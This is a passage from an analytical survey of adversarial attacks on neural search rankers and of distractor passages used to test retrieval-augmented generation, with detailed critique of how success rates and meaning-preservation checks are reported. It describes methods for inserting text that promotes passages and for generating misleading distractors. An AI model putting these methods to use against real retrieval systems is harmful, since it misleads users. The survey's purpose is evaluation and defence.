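| Ranker | MS MARCO, easier | MS MARCO, harder | TREC 2019, easier | TREC 2019, harder |
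|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM (main target) | 44.5 | 22.2 | 79.5 | 56.9 |
| DistilRoBERTa | 43.1 | 23.5 | 72.3 | 52.6 |
| ELECTRA | 43.1 | 17.0 | 76.2 | 53.7 |
| Qwen3-Embedding | 27.6 | 4.6 | 53.7 | 26.5 |
| RankZephyr | 19.0 | 5.6 | 41.1 | 23.5 |

The attack was nearly as effective against the two similar rerankers, so it does not depend mainly on peculiarities of MiniLM. It was much weaker against the other two, though perhaps partly for reasons unrelated to recognising bad text. The researchers chose passages by their ranks under MiniLM, and other rankers initially placed some of the easier ones below 100th. RankZephyr also makes it hard for a passage to climb far because it reorders overlapping groups of 20, moving ten places at a time. A passage has to finish in the top half of one group after another to get near the top.

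The researchers used a language model to suggest why 200 attacks failed. Among 100 easier passages, the most common reason was that the new sentence repeated what the passage already contained (40 cases). Among 100 harder ones, the most common reason was that the sentence was on a related but different topic (67 cases). These reasons are plausible guesses from the text alone, since nobody tested them by changing the sentence and ranking the passage again.

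### How the Diamond set reached 100%

Khosrojerdi and colleagues started with 1,000 random MS MARCO queries. For each query they took five easier and five harder passages, and they ran the loop on all 10,000. They published the results as two collections. The Gold set keeps the most successful sentence for each passage, however little it raised the rank. The Diamond set keeps an easier passage only if it reached the top ten and a harder one only if it reached the top 50.

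| Set | Passages | Number | In top ten | In top 50 | Average places gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | Easier | 5,000 | 62.2% | 93.1% | 59.2 |
| Diamond | Easier | 3,110 | 100% | 100% | 69.7 |
| Gold | Harder | 5,000 | 29.1% | 49.4% | 781.1 |
| Diamond | Harder | 2,470 | 58.9% | 100% | 983.1 |

The Diamond set contains no new attacks. Its easier half has 3,110 passages, exactly 62.2% of 5,000, so it consists of the Gold passages that reached the top ten, and its success rate is 100% because of that selection. In the harder half of the Gold set, 1,455 of 5,000 passages (29.1%) reached the top ten. The same 1,455 passages make up 58.9% of the 2,470 in the harder half of the Diamond set. The success rate roughly doubles only because the Diamond set leaves out many of the failures.

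The averages in the table imply that the 1,890 easier passages the filter removed rose an average of about 42 places. Many probably moved from ranks in the 80s or 90s into the 30s or 40s, which a developer would still want to know about.

Selection also makes the published results on sentence position hard to interpret, because each passage is counted only under the position that worked best for it. Among the Gold set's easier passages, 72.9% of those whose best position was the start reached the top ten, compared with 22.4% of those whose best position was after the fourth sentence or later. These figures describe different passages, so the gap between them doesn't measure the effect of moving a sentence. Passages with a late best position are necessarily longer, for example. Stronger evidence that the start works better is that it was the best position for 63% of passages, even though most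 passages offered several others.

The paper's comparison with earlier attacks has a similar problem, because only the Diamond set excludes failures. The paper concludes that the new sentences perform best, based on 100% for the Diamond set, 82.4% for IDEM and 87.9% for EMPRA. When failures are included, the new sentences score 62.2%, well below both earlier attacks.

Even that comparison is uncertain, because Khosrojerdi and colleagues say the earlier attacks were tested on the Diamond set but don't give the number of passages. If the figures for IDEM and EMPRA cover only the 3,110 Diamond passages, both attacks had an advantage, because another method had already promoted those passages. EMPRA would then have succeeded on 2,734 passages (87.9%), and its rate on all 5,000 could be anywhere from 55%, if it failed on all the others, to 92%, if it succeeded on all of them. IDEM's range would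 be 51% to 89%.

*EMPRA* reports results for all 5,000 easier passages from a sample drawn in the same way. The unaltered passages in both samples have the same average perplexity, 37.3, so the samples may be identical. With only a general ranker to help them, IDEM scored 65.3% on these passages and EMPRA 74.3%. Both scores are higher than the loop's 62.2%, even though the loop could consult MiniLM itself. However, the loop had stricter rules, because its sentences were not allowed to answer the query. It's therefore fair to conclude that the loop is not the strongest attack on these passages, but not that Qwen3-32B is a worse writer than BART.

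### The best of many attempts

The Gold set has no filter for success across passages, but it still keeps only the best sentence for each one. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt had a 2% chance of success, at least one of 50 attempts would succeed 64% of the time, close to the 62.2% in the Gold set. Treating 62.2% as the failure rate for an ordinary on-topic sentence could therefore overstate that rate by a factor of 30. The true chance per attempt isn't known, but the number of attempts was clearly large. A passage of three or four sentences has four or five places to insert a new one, so five rounds with one sentence each would allow at least 20 attempts, and the writer proposed several sentences at a time.

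The effect is even stronger when any rise in rank counts as a success. Suppose each added sentence changes the score at random and raises the passage half the time. At least one of 20 attempts would then raise the passage 99.9999% of the time. In the Gold set, 99.7% of the easier passages rose with at least one added sentence, but random changes could produce a rate that high, so the result is almost no evidence about the ranker.

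*Towards Imperceptible Document Manipulations against Neural Ranking Models* tests how much extra attempts help. Its method, IDEM, used a close imitation of the target ranker to choose among candidate sentences for each passage. With 100 candidates per passage, it moved 77.9% of the easier passages and 41.4% of the harder ones into the top ten. With 500, it moved 87.4% and 54.3%. The writer, target ranker and passages stayed the same, so the gains came from the extra candidates, but a reader could mistake the higher success rates for evidence of a weaker ranker.

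The gain was much smaller than the formula predicts. If the attempts had been independent, a rate of 77.9% with 100 candidates would imply more than 99.9% with 500. The gap arises partly because IDEM's imitation doesn't always pick the sentence that the target would score highest. Another reason is probably that sentences from the same writer resemble one another, so when the first hundred fail for a passage, the next four hundred often fail too.

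Best-of-many results therefore estimate how badly one ranker can do against a particular writer with a particular number of attempts. To estimate an average failure rate, a tester would have to choose the sentences before the ranker sees them. Tamber and Lin's random sentences came closer to this, although they were unrelated to the query. The loop could supply an average for on-topic sentences with little extra work, because the writer produces the first-round sentences before getting any feedback. For each passage, a tester could pick one of these sentences and one position at random, then report how often the altered passages reached the top ten.

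### Uses for a set of successful attacks

Selecting the sentences that worked is a reasonable way to measure what a determined attacker could do, because someone promoting a page would also discard the failures and publish the sentence that succeeded. For a developer worried about such attacks, the 62.2% figure is more useful than an average over ordinary sentences. It is also a minimum, since EMPRA did better on similar passages, although every test here began with the passage already on the reranker's list.

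The Diamond set is also useful for studying how MiniLM fails. A developer can read 3,110 examples of sentences that mislead it, each beside the original passage, without searching through thousands of attempts that had no effect. One clear example is enough to show that a weakness exists, however many attempts it took to find.

A fixed set of successes is less reliable for checking whether a new version of the ranker is safer. Suppose a developer retrains MiniLM, and the share of the easier Diamond passages that reach the top ten falls from 100% to 70%. Some of that fall would probably follow any retraining, even one that did nothing for robustness, because the loop chose the sentences to suit the old scores. New sentences might also succeed where the old ones now fail. A fair comparison would run the loop again on the new ranker, with the same passages and the same number of attempts.

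A model can learn from the Diamond examples. *Led to Mislead* trained the Qwen-based writer on different shares of them and tested it on the easier passages. 11% of those passages reached the top ten when the writer was trained on 40% of the examples, and 37% did when it was trained on all of them. A defender could use the same examples to train a detector, or add the correct relevance labels and train a ranker. Tamber and colleagues have shown that training on passages with inserted text can greatly reduce a ranker's errors.

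A detector would also need suitable negative examples. If every altered passage in its training data contains a sentence by Qwen3-32B and every normal passage was written by people, the detector may simply learn to recognise Qwen's writing. It would then flag harmless machine-written text and miss manipulation by a person or another model. The loop's discarded sentences could help because they come from the same model and prompt but did not raise the passage's rank much. Including them as a separate group would show whether the detector responds to what misleads the ranker or only to Qwen's style.

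## Generating distractor passages for systems that answer from retrieved text

An attack on a ranker puts an unhelpful passage near the top of the results. A person can skip that passage, but in many systems a language model writes the answer from the results. A distractor is a passage that resembles an answer but does not contain the correct one, and it can cause the model to answer incorrectly. Tests with distractors therefore have to measure the accuracy of the answer as well as the ranking.

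### From a retrieved passage to a wrong answer

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program puts the retrieved passages into a language model's prompt with the question and usually an instruction to answer from the passages. This gives the model facts newer than its training data, and an operator can update them by editing the collection. But the model processes every passage in the prompt and has to identify which of them answers the question.

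*The Power of Noise* (2024) reported that related passages without the answer lowered accuracy, while random passages did not and could even raise it. Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues repeated the experiment in *The Powerless Noise* (2026). They gave Llama 2 a passage with the correct answer next to the question and put other passages before that passage. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

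| Passages added | Related, without the answer | Random |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56.5 | 56.5 |
| 1 | 42.8 | 48.8 |
| 4 | 37.8 | 52.0 |
| 10 | 37.1 | 55.9 |
| 14 | 41.4 | 58.7 |

The gap probably exists because related passages contain candidate answers of the right type. If the question asks for a year, a passage on the same subject probably contains a year, which the model can mistake for the answer. A random passage rarely contains anything that looks like an answer.

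The apparent benefit of random passages came mostly from the setup, which cut answers off after 15 tokens and instructed the model to reply "NO-RES" if it found no answer. When Mazuryk and colleagues allowed 100 tokens, used each model's chat format and dropped the "NO-RES" instruction, Llama 3's accuracy fell slightly with 14 random passages, from 87.0% to 85.1%. They made these changes only in the random-passage test, so it's unclear how much related passages would still lower accuracy in the new setup.

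Evidence from newer models mostly agrees. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, had a language model write a distractor for each benchmark question. On MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 87.3% with no distractor, 85.0% with a random document and 37.4% with a written distractor. But on another dataset, MultihopRAG, DeepSeek-R1's score fell from 70.0% to 41.0% with a random document and only to 63.3% with a written distractor. *Toward Optimal Search and Retrieval for RAG* (2024) also found that passages close to the question did less harm than distant ones. It used ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions with several valid answers, so some close passages may have contained one of those answers.

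### The probability of not abstaining

Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measure how distracting a single passage is. Their prompt contains a question q and an irrelevant passage p. It tells the model to answer only from the passage, and to reply "NO-RESPONSE" if the answer isn't there. The distracting effect is the probability that the model does not abstain:

DE(q, p) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p)

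A program calculates the measure by subtracting the probability of the first token of "NO-RESPONSE" from 1. This takes little compute because the model doesn't need to generate any text.

One example question is "What movie has the song on the road again?", and the correct answer is *Honeysuckle Rose*. One generated passage states that many people wrongly believe the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. Llama-3.1-8B abstained on this passage with probability 0.6875, so the passage's distracting effect is 0.3125. A passage about other Willie Nelson songs in films scored only 0.03. The *Smokey* passage scored 1.0 with a smaller model, Falcon-3-3B, which answered "Smokey and the Bandit II" even when the prompt also contained the passage with the correct film.

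### Four kinds of distractor and a filter

Amiraz and colleagues generated distractors by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet the question, the correct answer and two worked examples. They used a separate prompt for each of four kinds of distractor. The examples below come from those prompts and are about the length of the Amazon, for which the correct answer is 6,400 km.

| Kind | What the passage has to do | Example |
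|---|---|---|
| Related topic | Discuss the subject, then turn to something similar, with correct facts | The Nile is over 6,650 km long |
| Hypothetical | Describe an imagined or past situation with a different answer | About 11 million years ago, the river was at most 500 km long |
| Negation | Give a wrong answer and mark it as wrong | An article with several errors put the length at over 8,000 km |
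| Modal statement | Give a wrong answer and mark it as uncertain | In the 1700s, experts estimated about 5,100 km |

Claude's passages didn't always match the kind the prompt asked for. The *Smokey* passage came from the modal prompt, but it plainly calls the belief incorrect, which makes it a negation. A passage from the negation prompt, about who started "roses are red, violets are blue", rejects Shakespeare and Byron as authors. It then credits the French poet Pierre de Ronsard, without a disclaimer, with the earliest romantic verses comparing flowers. Llama-3.1-8B answered with Ronsard, although its prompt also included a passage naming the correct poet, Edmund Spenser. This is weak evidence that the model misreads negation, because the passage presents the claim about Ronsard as true.

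A filter then removes passages that answer the question. It drops any passage that contains the correct answer word for word. It also drops any passage that implies "the answer to [question] is [answer]" according to an entailment model, which predicts whether one text implies another. The filter's reliability therefore depends on that model's accuracy.

The word-for-word rule also excludes passages that mention the correct answer to deny it. *Sieve and Sage* (Won, An and Lee, 2026) uses such passages. Its negated version of a text about the world's tallest building names the Burj Khalifa but denies that it is the tallest. "Negation" here means denying the right answer, whereas in the other study it means denying a wrong one, so their results aren't comparable.

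*PrismRAG* (2025) adds a round of revision. A model grades each distractor from 1 to 5 for relevance, for how well it distracts, and for similarity in length and format to the original passage. The model's comments then go into the prompt for the next draft. The format grade is useful because a distractor much shorter than the passages around it may be easy to dismiss by its length alone.

### Generated against retrieved distractors

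Amiraz and colleagues compared the four generated kinds with four retrieval methods on 4,700 questions from four datasets, taking one passage per method for each question. The simplest retrieval method takes the highest-ranked irrelevant passage from an embedding retriever. Another adds a reranker. The remaining two use what the researchers call answer-skewed retrieval, with and without the reranker. It searches with this vector:

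query vector − λ × answer vector

With λ = 1, a search about the Amazon's length looks for text near the question but away from "6,400 km". With λ = 2, most of the results were only weakly distracting or off-topic.

The ordinary retriever, especially with the reranker, was among the most distracting methods on every dataset. Of the generated passages, modal statements were the most distracting on average and related-topic passages the least. This fits the idea that wrong candidate answers are what distract the system, because the related-topic prompt is the only one that doesn't ask for a different answer to the question.

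Adding the reranker made the irrelevant passages near the top more distracting. An irrelevant passage that both the retriever and the reranker rank highly tends to closely resemble an answer. A test that uses distractors from a weak retriever will therefore underestimate how distracting irrelevant passages are for a system with a strong one. Better search should still put correct passages in the prompt more often.

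The reranked retriever produced the hardest passage more often than any other method, but for about 48% of questions one of the other seven methods did better. Three of those seven also retrieve real passages, so this figure doesn't measure the success of generated text. If all eight methods were equally good and never tied, one of the other seven would produce the hardest passage 87.5% of the time, so 48% is a good result for the reranked retriever. Someone who wants the hardest possible passage for every question should still try several methods.

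The researchers also computed the scores with seven answering models of 3 to 70 billion parameters. The ranking of passages by how distracting they were was largely the same across models, and the researchers conclude that the effect is mostly a property of the passage. That conclusion seems too strong, because scores can differ greatly between models even when the ranking is the same. The *Smokey* passage scored 0.04 with Llama-3.3-70B, 0.31 with Llama-3.1-8B and 0.97 with Llama-3.2-3B. The researchers call a passage hard if it scores above 0.8 and weak if it scores below 0.2, so this one is weak for the largest Llama and hard for the smallest. Testers can reuse a set of distractors on a new model, but they need to recompute the scores.

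### Accuracy when the correct passage is also present

A high score matters only if the passage also reduces accuracy in a realistic prompt. Amiraz and colleagues tested this on Natural Questions by putting one distractor beside a correct passage, in both orders. The table shows, for five of the seven models, the percentage of correct answers with the correct passage alone and the percentage points lost when a distractor was added.

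| Model | Correct passage only | Lost with weak distractor | Lost with hard distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.6 | 3.2 | 11.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.6 | 0.5 | 6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.1 | 1.0 | 5.9 |
| Falcon-3-7B | 84.1 | 2.6 | 10.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 80.9 | 5.4 | 11.5 |

Across all seven models, a hard distractor lowered scores by about 6 to 11.5 points and a weak one by at most 5.4. This is good evidence for the measure, because it predicts harm in a setting quite different from the one where it is computed.

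Ordinary ranking measures miss this harm. In *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs* (2025), Trappolini, Cuconasu and colleagues surrounded one relevant passage with either four weak or four hard distractors. Accuracy was 5 to 9 points lower with the hard ones, but nDCG is the same for both lists if all the distractors are labelled 0. Their measure adds up 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE) for the relevant passages, subtracts a third of the total distracting effect of the irrelevant passages, divides by the number of passages and applies the sigmoid function σ. If the relevant passage has a value of 0.9 and each of the four distractors has a distracting effect of 0.1, the result is σ((0.9 − 0.4/3) / 5) = 0.54. If each distractor's effect is 0.9, the result falls to 0.49.

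Larger and newer systems also have this weakness. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, studied wrong answers from GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with web search. They asked each failed question again with only the pages needed to answer it. If the model then answered correctly, they put the other pages back, and if it failed again, they attributed the error to distraction. Distraction was the main source of failure on questions about fast-changing facts. The procedure takes more computation than reading one probability, but it doesn't depend on how readily the model abstains.

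### What training on distractors teaches

Amiraz and colleagues also used their distractors as training data. They fine-tuned two Llama models on 800 questions from Natural Questions, pairing each question with five passages. One training set used the retriever's top five, another used the reranked top five, and a "hard" set used the most distracting passages from all eight methods. Half the questions in the hard set had a correct passage among the five.

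The test questions came with an equal mixture of these three kinds of passage list. Training on the hard set gave the best accuracy in seven of eight comparisons. The largest gain, reported as 7.5% in the paper's abstract, was for the 3-billion-parameter model on the WebQuestions dataset. The model answered 49.7% of questions correctly after training on the hard set, compared with 42.1% after training on ordinary retrieved passages.

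Most of that gain came from questions with no correct passage in the prompt, where accuracy rose from 20.7% to 35.0%. When the prompt included a correct passage, accuracy rose only from 55.1% to 58.7%. Without a correct passage, a model has to answer from memory, so the training seems mainly to have taught it when to ignore the passages in the prompt.

The gain may not come entirely from the hardness of the passages. Half of the hard training examples had no correct passage, but judging from the paper's accuracy figures, the same was true of only about a fifth of the ordinary retrieved lists in its Natural Questions test. Training on harmless passages, with the correct one missing just as often, might produce much of the same gain. The gain also depends on the mixture of lists in the test. On ordinary retrieved lists alone, the 8-billion-parameter model did slightly worse on all four datasets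 after training on hard passages than after training on retrieved ones. On Natural Questions, for example, it scored 51.8% instead of 54.9%.

*RAGShaper* (2026) reports a larger effect for a model that searches in several steps. The model's average score fell from 48.8 to 33.8 without distractor-based training. But that comparison also removed a separate step that injected noise, so the generated distractors may not account for the whole drop.

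### What the abstention measure leaves out

The distracting effect depends only on whether the model answers. A passage can therefore score near 1 without misleading the model, for example when the model remembers that the song is from *Honeysuckle Rose* and gives that answer despite the instruction to use only the passage. This matters for public test sets, because *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation* (2026) suggests that models often know the answers without retrieval.

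Amiraz and colleagues reply that memory would affect all passages for a question in a similar way, so the scores still put those passages in the right order. This is a reasonable defence of comparisons within one question, but it doesn't cover their fixed cut-offs of 0.2 and 0.8 or their averages over many questions, because the passages for a question with a famous answer could all end up in the hard group.

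Models differ in how much their memory affects the scores. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) gave a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B true but off-topic passages, with a similar instruction to use only the context. The model abstained in all 147 runs, although it answered 83.7% correctly without any passages. Memory therefore probably has little effect on this model's scores, at least when the passage is plainly irrelevant. By contrast, Falcon-3-3B often failed to abstain when instructed to, so its score of 1.0 for the *Smokey* passage may reveal little about the passage.

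Abstention also depends on the prompt. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports an experiment in which changing the prompt raised the abstention rate by 34.5 points. Mazuryk and colleagues found that in one setup over half of Llama 2's wrong outputs contained "NO-RES", even though the only passage in the prompt had the answer. A model that refuses this readily will make most distractors look harmless. Because the program checks for a single fixed phrase, it counts a refusal worded differently as distraction.

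A tester can cover most of these gaps by also saving the model's answer, asking it the question once with no passages, and checking whether a wrong answer came from the distractor.

### RARE and tests with altered context

*RARE* (Zeng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) accounts for answers the model has memorized by first asking each question without passages. The response that counts as correct then depends on whether the model answered correctly without them.

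| Passage in the prompt | Model knew the answer | Model did not know it |
|---|---|---|
| Contains the answer | Correct answer | Correct answer |
| Answer removed | Correct answer | "No such info" |

Abstention would count as correct in both cells of the bottom row under Amiraz and colleagues' measure. A model that ignores an unhelpful passage and answers from memory therefore counts as robust in RARE but distracted under their measure.

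RARE uses 6,000 generated questions about company filings, economic surveys and US housing programmes. To make an unhelpful passage, a program deletes the answer from the source passage. This is a milder distractor than a modal statement because it adds no wrong answer. Other versions of the passage keep the answer but reword the text by translating it into another language and back. A further test uses the results of three real retrievers.

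Across nine models, robustness to changed passages ranged from 0.36 to 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, while robustness to changed questions ranged from 0.55 to 0.65. Zeng and colleagues call passages the weakest point for every model, although two models scored lower with real retrieval. The prompt may partly explain the low passage scores, because it tells the model to answer strictly from the passages and to return "no such info" if they are unrelated. When the program deletes the answer from the passages, a model that already knows the answer but follows the prompt will fail the test.

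Fasolino studied passages that contain false statements. The study used fixed rules, rather than a language model, to swap names, change numbers or insert negations in three retrieved passages, for example by changing the Eiffel Tower's location to Madrid. The "fooled" rate is the share of answers that were correct with the original passages but not with the altered ones. The other columns give the share of all answers in which the system repeated a false detail or abstained.

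| Passages actually altered | Fooled (%) | Repeated a false detail (%) | Abstained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 31.3 |
| 1 | 35.7 | 10.8 | 34.8 |
| 2 | 54.0 | 23.5 | 46.0 |
| 3 | 72.0 | 15.2 | 62.9 |

The label "fooled" is misleading because it also covers refusals. With three altered passages, the model refused far more often than it repeated a falsehood. The right response in that case is also debatable. If every passage puts the tower in Madrid and the prompt forbids outside knowledge, answering "Madrid" follows the instructions, but a refusal is probably the best a user can hope for.

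The rows also cover different questions, since a rule can only alter a passage that contains something to change. When the program tried to change a number in all three passages, it succeeded only 6% of the time. In the top row, the model saw unaltered text but still abstained 31.3% of the time, compared with 12.2% across all ordinary clean runs. These questions were apparently harder, so the rising figures don't purely measure the effect of more false passages.

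An earlier version of the study had a more serious fault. Its rounding rule always altered at least one passage, even in the supposedly clean baseline. Fasolino withdrew that baseline, along with a ranking of the three rules by strength. In the new data, the model repeated swapped names and numbers in 15.2% of runs but repeated inserted negations in only 1.1%, though the automatic check probably misses some of the negations. Researchers also need to record what each generated distractor actually says, because a model told to write a modal statement may write something else.

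Won and colleagues use another rule for mixed evidence. When a correct passage and a conflicting one appear together, the system should reject the whole set. Amiraz and colleagues' accuracy test would count that refusal as an error. Either rule can make sense, since a doctor might prefer a warning and a trivia player might prefer an answer, but results scored under one rule can't be compared with results scored under the other.

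### Choosing between retrieved and generated passages

Retrieved distractors come from the material that the system will search, including its old dates and near-duplicates. For example, the anime series *One Piece* first aired on Cartoon Network in April 2005. For a question about that date, a real passage about new episodes on the channel in September 2007 scored the maximum of 1.0 with all seven of Amiraz and colleagues' models. Users of a system that searches the same collection could well encounter this passage.

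A small collection may have only one document on a subject, which leaves no similar document to retrieve as a distractor. A tester can generate one instead. Generated distractors also let the tester try out a particular kind of mistake, such as taking a rumour for a fact, before any document with that problem enters the collection.

Amiraz and colleagues put their generated passages straight into the prompt, so whether a retriever would return such passages is a separate question. It would certainly return some. *Towards More Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes a model-written passage that gives the wrong number of episodes for a season of *Chicago Fire*. Its similarity score was 1.41, compared with 1.22 for the best real passage. However, that passage closely restates the question, much like passages people write to rank highly, and a rambling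 hypothetical might never be retrieved. A tester can find out by adding the generated passages to the collection and running the retriever.

For one type of distractor, Hu and colleagues found a useful compromise: a language model rewrites the query instead of the passage. It might change "worldwide" to "in the United States", so that the search returns real pages that support a different answer. They preferred pages newer than the correct one, so that a model can't succeed just by choosing the newest page. The method needs a collection large enough to contain these pages, such as the web.

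Generated distractors also vary in difficulty. On SealQA, a set of hard search questions, those in *Lost in the Noise* lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 65.6% to 64.0%, but Lee and colleagues report a fall from 60.4% to 37.6% for gpt-oss-120b. Hu and colleagues dismiss these distractors as too easy, saying they lowered SealQA accuracy by only about 1%, which roughly matches the Gemini result but not the gpt-oss-120b result.

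*Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) argues that generated questions are good for testing coverage but aren't a representative sample of what users ask. The same is true of generated distractors. An error rate on retrieved passages can estimate how often a system will fail on its own collection, if the questions are realistic. An error rate on modal statements shows how the system handles them, however rare they are in practice. If a tester pools the two, the result depends on how many passages of each kind the test happens to include.

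## Checking that meaning and relevance labels survive

Every error rate in a perturbation test depends on a claim about the altered texts, for instance that a paraphrase kept the original's meaning. When the claim is false, the tester may count a correct response as an error or miss a real error.

### The same gist with a different label

A relevance label applies to a passage paired with a query, so a paraphrase can keep a passage's general meaning and still make its label wrong. Suppose the passage about *Bat Out of Hell* gives the release date as September 1977, and a paraphrase changes this to "the late 1970s". Most readers would call that a fair rewording, and the label for "who sang bat out of hell" shouldn't change. But the passage no longer gives the exact answer to "when did bat out of hell get released". Its label for that query should fall from 3 to 2 or 1, and a ranker that moves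 it down is correct.

An inserted sentence can cause the opposite problem. Suppose a model has to add an on-topic sentence to the passage about washing coffee mugs without answering the query "tablespoon in cup". It writes, "Fill the cup with hot water and add a tablespoon of vinegar, a sixteenth of its volume." The original text is unchanged, but the passage now accidentally contains the answer, so the label of 0 is no longer correct and the passage should rank higher.

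Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* that a label can also change while the meaning stays the same. For example, replacing "why" with "wherefore" makes the original label wrong if the task is to tell Modern English from Early Modern English.

*Brittlebench* (2026) tests language models on altered benchmark questions. Three experts judged whether the reference answer still fitted each altered question, which is a narrower criterion than sameness of meaning. The equivalent for a ranking test is whether the altered passage should keep its grade for the same query.

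### What automatic checks miss

An embedding check accepts an altered text if its similarity to the original is above a cut-off. A small edit barely affects the similarity, even when it changes something important. The one-word edits by Karmakar and colleagues changed a text's rank while keeping over 97% similarity to the original, and replacing 1977 with 1987 is also a one-word edit. The calculation doesn't include the query, so losing a date has the same effect on the similarity whether or not someone searched for that date.

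The check is also circular when the system under test is an embedding retriever, because it tends to discard the faithful paraphrases that encoders handle badly. The measured failure rate is then too low.

Similarity scores have no standard cut-off either. Morris and colleagues tuned theirs to 0.98 using people's judgments, whereas Jang and colleagues used 0.7 for their harder-to-read questions. Scores from different encoders aren't on a common scale, so a tester can't simply copy a cut-off from another study.

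Entailment models can also detect contradictions, but checking only for contradictions would pass the paraphrase with the blurred date, because "the late 1970s" is consistent with September 1977. To catch the lost detail, the tester has to check entailment in both directions. The original should imply the paraphrase, which shows that nothing was added, and the paraphrase should imply the original, which shows that nothing is missing. This stricter check also rejects paraphrases that drop a detail irrelevant to the query. It doesn't help with inserted sentences, because every insertion adds something. For those, the tester can check whether the altered passage implies the answer, but this requires knowing the answer.

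Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024), in *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, combined several of these filters. They trained a paraphrasing model to change the output of a program that classifies financial news as positive, neutral or negative. A paraphrase counted only if an entailment model gave contradiction a probability below 0.2, the embedding similarity was at least 0.8, and another model classified the sentence as acceptable English. They also limited changes in length and banned added phrases such as "however".

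Three of the paper's authors then checked successful attacks without knowing which method had produced them. The trained model's paraphrases kept the original sentiment label 59% of the time, compared with 50% for a rival attack that had to pass the same filters. Before this training, the paraphrasing model's successful attacks all kept the label, but it had succeeded on only 18 of the 41 source sentences in the check. Training a model to change the classifier's output apparently also taught it to exploit gaps in the filters. A filter that works well on ordinary paraphrases may therefore work much worse on paraphrases selected because they changed a ranking.

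One attack shortened an earlier sales figure from "EUR 59.9 million" to "EUR 59". An investor would probably still read the sentence as bad news, so the sentiment label may still be correct, but the sentence now gives a wrong answer to a query about that figure.

Perplexity and acceptability scores measure fluency. In *Led to Mislead*, the harder passages in the Gold set rose an average of 781 places after the insertion. Their average acceptability score stayed at 0.72, and their perplexity increased from 51.4 to 67.4. These figures suggest that the altered passages still read fairly well, but they can't show whether the new sentences answer the query. They also can't show whether a sentence is true, since "A US cup holds 14 tablespoons" is as fluent as the same sentence with the correct number, 16. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) describes a way to add more and more false facts to answers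 while preserving their fluency and grammar.

A simple rule can catch some errors that these scores miss. *Lost in the Request* (2026), a study of assistants that search email, accepts a reworded request only if it keeps every number and every protected string of text. This rule would catch the missing 1977 and the shortened sales figure. But it would also reject a faithful paraphrase that writes "16" as "sixteen", and it would accept the mug passage, since the inserted sentence removes nothing.

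A rewrite can keep the numbers and still change the claims. In a pilot for *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement* (2026), a model rewrote whole research papers, and none of the 28 rewrites passed the checks. Some changed how cautious a claim was, and others confused what the researchers intended to do with what they had done. Such failures are more likely in longer texts. If each sentence independently has a 98% chance of keeping its meaning, a four-sentence passage has a 92% chance of keeping its meaning throughout, and a 200-sentence paper has only a 2% chance.

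When the tester wants to change a fact, as with some distractors, the rules must ensure that the original fact does not survive. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) has a model replace one fact in every passage that states or implies it. The old value must disappear from all of these passages, because a single missed mention would leave the correct answer in the prompt. The original passages must also contradict the new claim.

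### Language models as judges of meaning

The remaining automatic option is to ask a language model whether the meaning survived. Frank and Afli tried three models as judges for PTEB. The table shows how closely each model agreed with people's similarity ratings, as an average rank correlation for texts of different lengths.

| Words per text | Correlation with people (%) |
|---|---|
| Under 5 | 83.0 |
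| 5 to 9 | 80.5 |
| 10 to 14 | 77.7 |
| 15 to 19 | 77.7 |
| 20 or more | 64.5 |

The rows don't all cover the same datasets, but on the six datasets with texts in both the shortest and the longest group, the average falls even further, from 82.8% to 60.5%. On two of those six, the judges did as well or better on the long texts, while on STS14 the correlation dropped from 78.9% to 31.6%. An MS MARCO passage averages 58 words, so a tester who paraphrases passages is working in the length range where these judges were least reliable.

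The judges' ratings were closest to people's on pairs with nearly the same meaning, which make up most of a paraphrase check. However, a judge that gives high ratings too freely would also look accurate on these pairs. Among the Gemma models, the 12-billion-parameter version did almost as well as the 27-billion version, with a correlation of 82.8%, but the correlation fell to 72.7% for the 4-billion version and 33.3% for the 1-billion version.

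People rated PTEB's paraphrases in eight languages, with 50 pairs per language and two ratings per pair. Frank and Afli included an almost identical pair and an unrelated one to catch careless raters, and rejected one person's ratings. They decided in advance that a language would pass if its mean rating was at least 3 out of 5, and all eight passed. However, a passing mean can hide many bad paraphrases, since 16% of the individual pairs in French and Swahili scored below 3, as did 30% in Hausa.

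PTEB's search results have even less support from human raters, because Frank and Afli collected no ratings for English or Danish, the languages of its two search datasets, though they did try to recruit Danish raters.

Two models judging the same edits can disagree widely. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) had two models check edited texts, including "placebo" edits such as synonym swaps. A Qwen model accepted 44 to 72% of the placebo edits, depending on the dataset, and gpt-oss-120b accepted 88 to 97%. Across all kinds of edit, kappa for their decisions ranged from 0.06, barely better than chance, to 0.55. The study kept only edits that both models accepted, which is cautious, but both can still wrongly accept the same edit.

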